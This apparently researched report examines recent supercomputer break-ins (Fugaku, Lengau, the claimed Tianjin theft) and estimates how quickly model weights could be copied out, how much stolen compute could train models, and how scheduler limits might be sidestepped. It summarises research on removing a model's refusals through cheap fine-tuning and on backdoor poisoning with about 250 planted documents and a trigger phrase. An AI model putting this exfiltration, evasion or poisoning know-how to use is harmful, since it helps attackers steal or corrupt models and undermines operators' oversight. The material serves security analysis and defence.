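Nobody has publicly established who broke into Fugaku or why. RIKEN hasn't reported mining or any other unauthorised job, which would be the clearest sign that the intruder wanted computing time. Collecting keys and trying them elsewhere fits espionage, resale or mining equally well, as it did in 2020. The intruder had only three or four days before RIKEN cut off access, so those first actions may be weak evidence of the final aim.

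There is no published evidence that the attacker at Fugaku or the intruders at Lengau used AI tools. On 5 November, five days before the Fugaku break-in began, Japan's national cybersecurity office warned businesses that attackers were searching the internet for exposed websites on a large scale, and were probably using AI to research and breach their targets. This was a general warning about a run of earlier leaks. RIKEN itself used AI to analyse its logs after the attack, and plans to use it for defence.

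The warning also urged organisations to check which of their pages and functions outsiders could reach, and to keep these to a minimum, because intruders had been getting in through administration screens and functions that nobody had meant to expose. An attacker with AI tools might find such pages faster, but a public status page on a famous supercomputer is easy to find by hand, so the choice of target is no evidence for or against the use of AI.

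#### Conditions for restart

In its first notice, RIKEN said that before reopening Fugaku it would fix the exploited flaw, rebuild the servers the intruder had entered, rethink the network's layout and adopt security measures that use AI. In its second, it said it would separate its public services from the management network and decide on a reopening date only after this and the other work. It had already taken the dashboard offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*.

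Separation is the most important of these conditions because it addresses the route as well as the particular flaw. If RIKEN only patched the dashboard, the next flaw in it would give attackers the same route.

RIKEN, which has outsourced maintenance of the operations system, also wants to change how it divides work with the contractor so that both can react faster in an emergency. It promised a reform plan and an investigating committee with outside experts. It had briefed the police in Saitama, where its headquarters are, and in Hyogo, which includes Kobe. Seki said his ministry would consider how to apply the lessons to research computers across Japan.

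By 22 November, RIKEN had not announced a restart date or named the committee's members. Fugaku had been closed for eight days by then, compared with ten in total for ARCHER in 2020.

### How the 2026 break-ins differ from 2020

Of all the operators, LRZ gave its users the clearest explanation of the 2020 method. Ermert reports in *Nach Angriff auf HPC-Systeme*, an article on the German technology site heise, that LRZ said the attackers had taken over user accounts on outside systems whose private keys had empty passphrases. They then logged in normally and used a software flaw to gain administrator rights. This supports other centres' inference at the time that the intrusion spread from site to site through unprotected keys.

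At Fugaku the sequence was reversed. The intruder entered through a web server, reached the operators' network and obtained the users' keys last. Neither RIKEN nor CSIR has reported a stolen user account as the first way in. This is a real difference at Fugaku, where RIKEN has identified the entry point, but it means little at Lengau, because CSIR hasn't published how that intrusion began.

The difference affects who was at fault. RIKEN's 2021 security white paper made RIKEN responsible for protecting Fugaku itself, along with its storage, software and network, and made users responsible for their own accounts and credentials. The intruder got in through a part of the system that RIKEN was responsible for. Users who had left unprotected keys on Fugaku had also failed in their responsibility, but the keys were exposed only because RIKEN had failed in its own.

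But the difference disappears once an intruder has the keys. If one of those 430 keys has worked at a centre, that centre may now be at the start of the chain LRZ described.

The University of Tokyo's computing centre (東京大学情報基盤センター) had already disclosed, in *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), that someone had gained administrator rights on a temporary server that managed users of HPCI, Japan's shared supercomputing network. The intruder may have taken the IDs and encrypted passwords of about 400 users and three administrators. The centre found no further damage at that point, asked users to change their passwords and switched to a more secure server. As at Fugaku, the weak point was a supporting server that did no research computing.

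RIKEN's contractor noticed the Fugaku intruder after about two days. By comparison, the Tokyo server was exposed for three weeks, from 15 September to 5 October 2021, and in Oslo in 2011 about seven weeks passed between the first change to the login node and Nixon's examination of it. Two days was still too long to protect the private keys, because they are tiny files stored in a predictable place, and someone who can read every home directory can copy hundreds of them in minutes.

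## Copying data out of a supercomputer, and what that means for model weights

Research data and AI models take up far more space than private keys, so an intruder who copies them out has much more traffic to hide. The largest claimed theft from a supercomputer is 10 petabytes, enough to fill about 10,000 good laptops at one terabyte each, from China's National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin. Neither the centre nor the Chinese government has confirmed the theft, and the samples that outside researchers have described total only a few gigabytes.

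### The alleged theft from Tianjin

The Tianjin centre opened in 2009 and was the first of its kind in China. It has more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies, according to Yee's CNN report *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, which brought the case to wide attention in April 2026.

Someone calling himself airborneshark1 first advertised the data for sale on a criminal forum on 4 February, according to SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram. SpyCloud, a security company that collects and analyses stolen data, thinks the same person runs both accounts.

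The only description of the method comes from the seller. In *NSCC hack*, Marc Hofer, who writes the cybersecurity blog NetAskari, recounts an exchange with a person he found on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker. This person said he had got in through a compromised "VPN domain controller" and had taken about six months to copy 10 petabytes, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to extract and store the data. He also claimed that he still had access to the centre.

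A VPN (virtual private network) lets outside users into a private network over an encrypted connection. A domain controller is the server that checks logins for a network, and an intruder who controls it can usually log in as anybody. CNN's version mentions only a compromised VPN "domain", which could mean much less. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, an article on an aviation site, notes that the centre's public website has a VPN login. That makes the story possible, but most research centres offer remote access.

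Hofer couldn't confirm any of this. He saw a screenshot of the botnet's storage that showed roughly the claimed amount of data, but screenshots are easy to fake.

The samples are better evidence. In NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, Hofer judged the files he looked at to be genuine. They included technical reports, radar data, users' login details and screenshots of the centre's internal directories. One document, classified as secret for ten years, described simulated tests of a bunker-busting weapon in 2025. SpyCloud found a user manual for a cluster called HPC1 and a folder of aerodynamic modelling for aircraft. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the samples were exactly what he would expect from the centre and reflected the range of its customers.

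One client's stolen login would normally expose only that client's files, so files from several clients, together with the screenshots, suggest that somebody got into the centre's own systems. But the experts were all judging files that the seller had chosen to release. There are also fewer independent opinions than the coverage suggests, because Hofer both wrote the blog posts and was one of CNN's experts.

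The samples barely help in judging how much the intruder took. Hofer estimated their size at a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of 10 petabytes.

The price has also caused confusion. SpyCloud reported that the seller wanted 10 Monero coins, or about $320, for everything. But $320 was probably the price of one coin, so ten would have cost about $3,200, close to the $3,000 that Hofer says the seller charged just to see the list of files. CNN reported a price of hundreds of thousands of dollars for full access. A preview fee followed by an auction would explain most of the jump from $320, which Fliegerfaust treats as a reason for scepticism.

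PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* quotes a malware archivist known as Vx-underground, who found the story strange because he had never heard of the name FlamingChina. This isn't strong evidence against the claim, because Hofer thinks the name is a temporary alias.

CNN asked China's science ministry and its internet regulator for comment and reported no reply. Fliegerfaust found no warning on the centre's notices page on 10 April, but the newest notice there dated from June 2023, so the centre may no longer use the page. No official Chinese confirmation or denial has come to light since.

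### Whether 10 petabytes could leave unnoticed

The claimed theft implies a steady rate of copying:

10 petabytes ÷ 180 days = 10,000,000,000 megabytes ÷ 15,552,000 seconds ≈ 640 megabytes a second

This is about 5 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of the connections that large research centres use, though hiding that much traffic would be harder. It comes to about 56 terabytes a day, while all of ARCHER2's users together moved about 42 terabytes a day off that machine in early 2026. If Tianjin's normal outgoing traffic was similar, the theft would have more than doubled it for six months.

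Cary suggested that the intruder avoided raising an alarm by sending the data to many servers, so that no single destination received a suspicious amount. Fliegerfaust adds that research centres move large volumes of simulation output anyway, which would help hide a steady flow. Neither argument explains why nobody noticed the total, which a centre can measure at its main internet connection. Hofer thought that somebody would eventually have noticed, and suspected help from an insider.

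The thief would also need 100,000 hijacked computers to store a single copy, using 100 gigabytes on each. Renting the space from a cloud company at $20 a terabyte would cost about $200,000 a month, which is comparable to the asking price. A buyer who wanted everything would need another six months to download it at the same speed.

The intruder probably got in, but the claim of 10 petabytes is doubtful. Hofer suggested the seller may have exaggerated the amount stolen to raise the price. A theft of 100 terabytes, a hundredth of the claim, would still be very serious for the centre's clients, and copying that much out over six months would have required only about 6 megabytes a second.

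### Why a model is easier to take than an archive

The size of a model's weights is simple to work out:

size of the file = number of parameters × bytes used to store each one

A model's weights consist of individual numbers called parameters, which often take up two bytes each. At that size, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it out at the rate claimed for Tianjin would take 52 minutes.

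The table compares that rate with 10 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections exceed.

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 640 megabytes a second | At 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 13 billion parameters | 26 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 4 hours |
| Model with 176 billion parameters | 352 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 10 hours |
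| Model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 52 minutes | 2.3 days |
| The claimed Tianjin archive | 10 petabytes | 180 days | 32 years |

An intruder copying at the slower rate would add about 2% to ARCHER2's normal outgoing traffic. At that rate, copying the weights of even a trillion-parameter model would take less than three days, so a thief would not need the speed or the botnet that the Tianjin seller described.

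The thief may not have to copy the whole file. He can first round each number to fit into half a byte, a process called quantisation, which cuts 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality. He can also skip most of what a training run saves. For BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, a full save of the training state took up 2.3 terabytes, while the weights alone were about 350 gigabytes.

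A stolen research archive is also harder to use than stolen weights, because it consists of many files in specialised formats and a thief has to work out which ones matter. Hofer told CNN that probably only state intelligence services could get anything useful out of the Tianjin data. Weights come as a few very large files with recognisable names, and anyone can run them on rented GPUs with free software. However, a tenth of an archive is still worth something to a thief, whereas a tenth of a weight file is close to useless.

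The American research institute RAND took nearly the opposite view of size in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how AI companies can protect their models. It assumed that terabytes of weights would be easier to guard than smaller secrets, such as a model's design, because a company can more easily monitor or prevent such a large transfer. This is right for a company whose servers mostly send out text, since 2 terabytes is as much data as nearly 700 million answers of 500 words, at about 3 kilobytes each.

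Two terabytes is about 5% of one day's outgoing traffic on ARCHER2, an academic supercomputer. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists data transfer among the standard services of a supercomputer's access zone. Centres build fast connections so that researchers can download their results, and some route large transfers around the ordinary firewall because it would slow them down. Researchers also download published models and share their own, so even a file that plainly contains model weights needn't look odd.

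To read the model weights, an intruder needs root access or the stolen login of someone on the project, since team members share their models with one another.

### Which weights are on public machines

#### Published models

Many of the weights on academic clusters are copies of models that anyone can download, so an intruder gains nothing by stealing them. Researchers use these copies for experiments or as a starting point for their own models. RAND excluded such models from its report because there is no longer any value in securing a particular copy.

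#### Models that haven't been released yet

Some models spend months on a public machine before release. BLOOM was on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, from March 2022 until its release that July. Two Swiss universities and CSCS, one of the centres that closed in May 2020, trained the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on CSCS's Alps machine and released it in September 2025. Developers trained the 13-billion-parameter Fugaku-LLM on Fugaku and published it in May 2024.

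Someone who stole one of these models during training would have had it a little early, since the teams planned to publish them. BLOOM's team also released intermediate versions. An unfinished model might be useful to someone who wanted to embarrass the team, but a person who wants a capable model can download a stronger one from a company that gives its weights away.

#### Fine-tuned models

Research groups often train a published model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning when the amount of new data is small. For example, researchers in Tokyo trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Japanese text using ABCI, a public Japanese supercomputer built for AI, and released the result in 2023 as Swallow.

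Most of the models known to be on these machines are open, partly because teams announce the models they publish. A group that fine-tunes a model for a company, or for a paper it hasn't written yet, has little reason to tell anybody. The share of private models is therefore unknown, and probably higher than the published cases suggest.

#### Models trained on confidential data

With these models, the people at risk are those whose data was used to train them. The University of Florida trained GatorTron, a medical language model, on its HiPerGator supercomputer, using clinical notes from more than two million patients. The team removed identifying details first and later released the weights. NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, trained a similar model on notes from about 387,000 patients, but used its own cluster, where outside researchers don't have accounts.

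Removing names beforehand matters because language models memorise some of their training text. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's names and telephone numbers. Someone who stole a model trained on raw medical records could try the same for as long as they liked. GatorTron's release suggests that its developers thought this risk was low after the notes had been cleaned. There is no publicly documented case of a model trained on raw records and stored on an open cluster, though a hospital would be unlikely to publicise one.

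#### Commercial models

Companies normally keep the weights of their best models on their own systems or in rented data centres, though some are kept on public machines. When the French company Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an Italian public supercomputer, for their resources and help. It didn't say how much of the work it did there, and it published that model's weights anyway. But since 2024 the EU has opened its public supercomputers to AI start-ups, some of which won't want to publish the models they train.

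In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is the clearest case of a leading company's closed weights on a publicly owned research machine. Venado isn't an open academic cluster, however, and Los Alamos moved it to a classified network that year.

Keeping weights off public clusters doesn't entirely protect a company from break-ins there, as the theft of Cisco's source code in 2004 showed. An AI company's employee who types a company password on a compromised university machine could expose the company in the same way.

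### What security level an open cluster could meet

Based on interviews with 32 experts, the RAND report defines five security levels (SL) for model weights, according to which attackers a system could probably keep out. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that RAND's team also identified 38 distinct ways to attack a system and get at the weights.

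| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
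| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The centres breached in 2020 probably fell short of SL2. The attackers relied on stolen logins, Helling found their tools in Munich unsophisticated, and the same approach worked at one site after another. A well-run centre can probably reach SL2 now. ARCHER2, for instance, requires a one-time code, which makes a stolen key much less useful. The Fugaku break-in is harder to place on this scale because nobody has established who did it or how much effort it took.

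SL3 is a much bigger step for an open cluster because the system must withstand attacks by insiders, and thousands of people from other institutions have valid logins on a shared machine. Most of them are no threat, but the centre didn't hire them and can't supervise them.

RAND's approach also relies on limiting access to the weights. RAND argues that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that lets people use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. A later RAND report on protecting the research ideas behind AI adds that a company can gather its weights in a few well-guarded places, which it can't do with ideas.

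Academic researchers often need the whole weight file because they fine-tune models, study how they work internally, and copy them to other machines to check results. A centre could set aside a closed section of the machine for sensitive models and admit only a few vetted people. That section might reach SL3, but it would effectively no longer be an open cluster.

Academic supercomputers can't meet the higher levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first version of a standard for the top level. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described a facility of this kind, divided into strictly separate parts, with one-way data links. Researchers who log in from dozens of countries and download terabytes of results couldn't work in such a facility. Less detail is available on a standard for the middle of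 the scale, although NIST (2026) listed a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop.

The last public estimate of AI companies' security levels came in *Security*, a talk from May 2025. In it, the co-leader of the task force behind the SL5 standard guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or working towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was one person's impression, and companies may have improved since. If it was right, a typical AI company was about one level ahead of a good academic centre.

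This doesn't mean every academic cluster should aim for SL3. RAND designed the levels for models whose theft would do serious harm, and most models known to be on public clusters aren't of that kind. The case for a higher level depends on whether a centre accepts unpublished models from start-ups or models trained on private records.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights from a public cluster

There is no public record of model weights being stolen from a public research cluster. None of the operators hit in 2020 or 2026 has reported such a theft, and CNN, Hofer and SpyCloud do not mention weights among the Tianjin samples. The Tianjin centre does sell AI computing, according to Fliegerfaust, so the larger archive, if it exists, could well contain models.

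In 2024, RAND counted one leak, "arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Both began with someone who had been allowed to have a copy, and apparently neither involved intruders. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, including academics, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a quantised version of an older model.

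The lack of a recorded theft of model weights is only moderate evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves little trace, and centres investigating a break-in look first for altered programs and stolen logins. A research group with an unpublished model on Fugaku would be as unsure whether it had been copied as RIKEN is about the other research files there. A stolen model may also never surface, because the thief can run it privately.

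## Whether stolen public computing power could train or alter an AI model

An intruder who finds no model worth copying on a supercomputer could still use its GPUs to make his own. A week on 5% of a new public AI machine would be enough to train a small language model from scratch, but anyone can download better ones for free. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take the whole machine more than three months. Adapting an existing model would take little enough computing to fit into one ordinary job.

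### How much computing a break-in could yield

The amount of computing that goes into a model is the product of four numbers:

FLOP obtained = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses this formula in its methods guide, *Estimation*, for models whose developers don't publish a total.

No intruder is known to have entered RIKYU, but it makes a good test case because RIKEN publishes its specification in detail. Each of the machine's 400 nodes has four Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. RIKEN's *System Overview* gives each GPU a peak speed of 9.7 million billion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses one byte per number. The combined peak for all 1,600 GPUs is 15.5 billion billion operations a second.

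Only about half of that is usable for ordinary training. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) lists almost the same speed per GPU, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero, which works only if many of the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. In ordinary training they aren't, so RIKYU's realistic peak is about 7.8 billion billion operations a second.

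No training run reaches the chips' peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs, and according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 models. The Swiss team that trained Apertus on the public Alps machine did slightly worse. Its report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations over about 6 million GPU-hours, or roughly 310 trillion operations a second per GPU. That is a little under a third of the chip's peak, not counting failures and downtime. An intruder would be working without the centre's engineers, so 30% is probably generous.

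Five per cent of RIKYU is 20 nodes, or 80 GPUs. Over a week, which has 604,800 seconds, they would yield:

80 × 4.86 million billion × 0.3 × 604,800 ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

RIKEN's published peak, without halving, would give 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure could also be lower than 7 × 10²², because many teams train in 16-bit arithmetic, which reduces rounding errors. Lockwood's technical notes on these chips list the 16-bit speed as half the 8-bit speed, which would cut the week's yield to 3.5 × 10²² FLOP.

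### What that would train

Epoch AI also has a rule of thumb that the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the team's own estimate.

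The table shows how long RIKYU would take to train models of different sizes using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of its realistic peak. Training would take twice as long in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | FLOP | All of RIKYU | 5% of RIKYU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² | 10 hours | 8 days |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 33 days | 1.8 years |
| GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates it | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days | 5.7 years |
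| Grok 4, as Epoch AI estimates it | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 years | 136 years |

The smallest model in the table is the size of the smallest Llama 2, which Meta released for free in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 (2019) took less than 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-3 (2020) took more, so the stolen week of computing falls between them. Training methods have improved since then, and a skilled team could now train a much better model with the same computing, but it would still be far weaker than the best free models. The software catalogue that RIKEN published in April 2026 lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 among the models to be installed on RIKYU, so an intruder would spend the week training a model worse than those planned for the machine.

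Epoch AI labels GPT-4's figure low-precision because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the duration. But even if the figure is two or three times too high, an intruder would need all of RIKYU for more than a month, and nobody could do that unnoticed. The resulting model would also be less impressive than it once was, since Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 and expects around 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

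xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings. Repeating it would take 6.8 years on the whole of RIKYU, and the machine would probably be due for replacement before the run finished.

The stolen week amounts to 13,440 GPU-hours. RIKEN charges RIKYU's users 300 yen per GPU-hour, so that much computing would cost them about 4 million yen, or $25,000. Commercial computing costs more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, and at the same price per operation, the stolen week would be worth about $70,000. Either sum is large for a student but very small for a criminal group or a state.

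### Why a large hidden run would be difficult

Training, unlike mining, can't run on whatever processors are free. The GPUs depend on one another at every step, so a thief needs to get a block of linked GPUs at the same time and keep them.

An intruder trying to train a large AI model on a public supercomputer would lack the staff support that the authorized Apertus project received. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of about three months on as many as 4,096 GPUs. CSCS gave the project its own section of the machine and manually reassigned nodes from other groups when a deadline approached. The work exposed faults that involved the GPU drivers, operating system, network and storage all at once. When one piece of the model's code wouldn't run at scale, CSCS engineers wrote a replacement.

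The project also caused disruption, although it was legitimate. Converting the training text into tokens loaded the shared storage so heavily that other users temporarily had trouble with their files. Web crawling from CSCS looked so much like an attack that internet providers raised alerts, and CSCS risked having its addresses blocked. Staff could resolve these problems by talking to the team, but the same complaints about an unknown user would probably lead to an investigation.

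Most of this applies to runs with thousands of GPUs, and an 80-GPU run would be easier to hide. For example, its training text wouldn't be much of a problem. The Apertus text took up about 63 terabytes, or roughly 4 bytes a token. At that rate, the 1.7 trillion tokens that a 7-billion-parameter model could train on in the stolen week would take up about 7 terabytes, equal to two days of ARCHER2's normal incoming traffic.

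#### The scheduler

The scheduler's job limits would probably stop the thief first. During RIKYU's early-access period, RIKEN capped ordinary jobs at four nodes and 96 hours. Such a job yields about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the thief would need nine unlinked jobs to match the week on 20 nodes. The limits may have changed since the machine went into production.

Job limits differ between centres. TSUBAME4.0 (2025), the Tokyo machine, stops every job after 24 hours and lets one user run 30 jobs at once on weekdays and 100 at weekends. ABCI's *Job Execution* allows a job in its "Spot" service to use up to 21,504 node-hours, more than six times the 3,360 in the stolen week on RIKYU.

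Other users may also complain about the queue. In June 2026, Kyushu University's *Notice of Change to the Limit on the Number of Simultaneous Job* (2026) told users that the university was changing the per-user limit on simultaneous jobs because one person submitting many jobs in a short time had repeatedly delayed everyone else's on part of its Genkai supercomputer. The people submitting those jobs were presumably honest researchers, but the case suggests that heavy use gets noticed because it makes others wait, even if nobody suspects a break-in.

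RIKEN bills for RIKYU in arrears and plans to send the invoices for October to December 2026 in January 2027. A project leader who never checked the usage portal might not learn of a November theft until the invoice arrived, two months after the theft ended.

#### Ways round the obstacles

None of these barriers is absolute. A time limit is mostly an inconvenience, because a training program can save its state and resume in the next job. The Apertus scripts wrote a final save shortly before each job ran out of time. The team's next model trained partly in whatever night and weekend windows were free, on schedules that changed at short notice, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), although it had 256 or 512 reserved nodes whenever it ran.

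An intruder with root could start programs on the nodes without going through the scheduler. But on a busy machine, his program would share GPUs with somebody's research job, and one or both would slow down or run out of memory. Root on the scheduler itself would work better, because he could give his jobs priority and tamper with the accounts.

An intruder might also avoid needing one large block of GPUs. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 GPUs spread over three continents. The training took 42 days and, by the rule of thumb, used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly the same as the stolen week on RIKYU. Everyone was cooperating, and the team had designed methods to reduce traffic between sites. Still, small models no longer need to be trained on a single machine, and someone with stolen logins at several centres could in principle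 copy the approach.

An intruder could therefore hide a week-long run on 80 GPUs at a centre that doesn't look closely at its jobs, but could not realistically hide a run on thousands of GPUs for months.

### Smaller jobs

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes relatively little computing power because the model has already been trained. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning a free 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred long novels, takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One RIKYU node could do that in about two hours. Real jobs are less efficient, but even a full day on one node would cost only about $180 at RIKEN's prices. The scheduler would treat an intruder's fine-tuning run as a small job, and it would look like researchers' everyday work.

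Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most refusals from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with a single GPU and for less than $200. Breaking into a supercomputer to do this is also unattractive because it would save the intruder less than $200.

#### Running models and generating data

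Stolen computing time is more useful for running a large model, which takes continuous computing rather than a single short job. One RIKYU node has about 740 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model quantised to half a byte per parameter.

A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates, so one node could in theory produce about 40,000 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model. Memory speed limits text generation more than arithmetic does, so a tenth of that rate is a safer guess. At the lower rate, a node would produce about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly 2 billion words, in a week. A criminal could use this to write fraudulent messages, and a developer could use it to produce training data, since small models learn well from the output of larger ones. A week on one node would cost about $1,300 at RIKEN's prices.

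An intruder on RIKYU might not need to submit a job to use the AI models on the machine. RIKEN's RiVault gateway lets users send questions to the models from a web page or a program. Someone with a stolen login that worked on the gateway could use the models for free, subject to whatever checks RIKEN has built in.

#### Altering a model that belongs to someone else

An intruder can also alter a model with little computing power. With root access, he could replace a weights file on shared storage with a version he had modified elsewhere, or add documents to the text that a team is about to train on.

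In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, at every model size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. That behaviour is harmless, but nobody would find 250 documents by chance in 63 terabytes of text, and research groups rarely have a reason to compare their files with a clean copy after a break-in elsewhere on the machine. Planting documents is therefore probably a more realistic threat to models on public clusters than covert training, though no operator has reported it happening.

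### Other ways to get the computing power

A person who wants 7 × 10²² FLOP can rent it. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 assumed a price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The stolen week equals roughly 35,000 H100-hours. The disadvantage for a criminal is that renting usually leaves a payment record, and the provider can close the account.

Attackers who use stolen cloud accounts avoid both the cost and the record. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that attackers had used stolen cloud logins to run commercial language models, and estimated that the victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. Two days at that rate would exceed the commercial value of the stolen week on RIKYU. Later that year, Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen access keys to sell access to Microsoft's AI image service with the safeguards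 bypassed. Such thieves can use leading models, which no public cluster can match, without knowing anything about training.

#### Hijacked commercial clusters

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines, much as a scheduler does on a supercomputer. Anyone who could reach its job interface over the internet could run commands on the cluster without logging in. Its developer, Anyscale, considered this a design choice because it intended Ray for use inside closed networks. Many companies exposed it to the internet anyway. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting this for at least seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. In November 2025, it described a second wave.

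These attackers had direct access to GPUs set up for AI, so they are the closest comparison for what a thief would do with a hijacked RIKYU. Oligo reported that they mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and data, and in the second wave also attacked other websites. It did not report anyone training a model. Mining earns money immediately, while a trained model has to compete with free ones.

Mining is easier to recognise than an unauthorised fine-tuning job, which resembles the authorised jobs on an AI cluster, so some of the thieves may have trained models without Oligo noticing.

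#### Smuggled chips

States and large companies that can't buy AI chips legally have a better option than hijacking computers, which is to buy smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is almost 90 times the number of GPUs in RIKYU, and the buyers can keep the chips running for years. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end is several times RIKYU's total.

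#### A false application

An insider can ask for computing time. Users of RIKYU need a project, a project representative who adds them, and a registration of their personal details, but these checks verify who they are, not what they will run. The NSF-funded researcher used $150,000 worth of machine time to mine bitcoins. At RIKYU's prices, that sum would buy about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP, six times what the intruder gets in his week.

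The European Union makes large allocations of computing time fairly easy to obtain. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, set up "AI factories" to give companies access to them. In 2025 it offered start-ups and small firms up to 50,000 free GPU-hours through a fast application route. A dishonest start-up could get several times the intruder's 13,440 GPU-hours without breaking into anything, but its name would be on the application and a reviewer would see the project description.

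### Whether public computing adds to the risk

Public AI computing has grown quickly. In January 2024, the US started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to machines and models that government agencies and companies contribute. In July 2025, the British government promised to expand its own AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, twentyfold by 2030. People disagree about whether machines like these help dangerous capabilities spread.

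The argument for worrying starts from falling costs. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that better chips and training methods let more and more people build AI models with a given level of ability. On this view, the same week of stolen computing time becomes more valuable every year. The three also expected the biggest spenders to reach new capabilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

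The case that stolen computing power could train an important AI model is strongest in biology. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. His officials evidently thought that a small amount of computing could matter in biology. An intruder using 5% of RIKYU would pass the lower threshold in ten days. Crossing it only triggered a report and didn't mean that the model was dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

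Operators already control access to these machines. RIKEN gives fuller documentation only to users who have passed a screening, apparently for export control. The task force that designed NAIRR recommended in 2023 that it vet both users and their projects. Both measures screen applicants, so they do little against someone who logs in as an approved user.

By contrast, Girish Sastry, Heim and co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should govern AI partly by controlling large-scale computing, but should leave small-scale computing alone. That would exempt almost any computing an intruder could steal from a public cluster. They acknowledged as a limit of their approach that specialised models with dangerous abilities might need little computing. Heim co-wrote both papers, which are compatible because the other covers where capability spreads over time, while this one covers which controls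 are worthwhile.

The British and European programmes suggest that governments there made a similar judgement, because they wouldn't widen access so fast if they thought misuse outweighed the benefits. This is only an inference from their actions, and they may not have considered theft.

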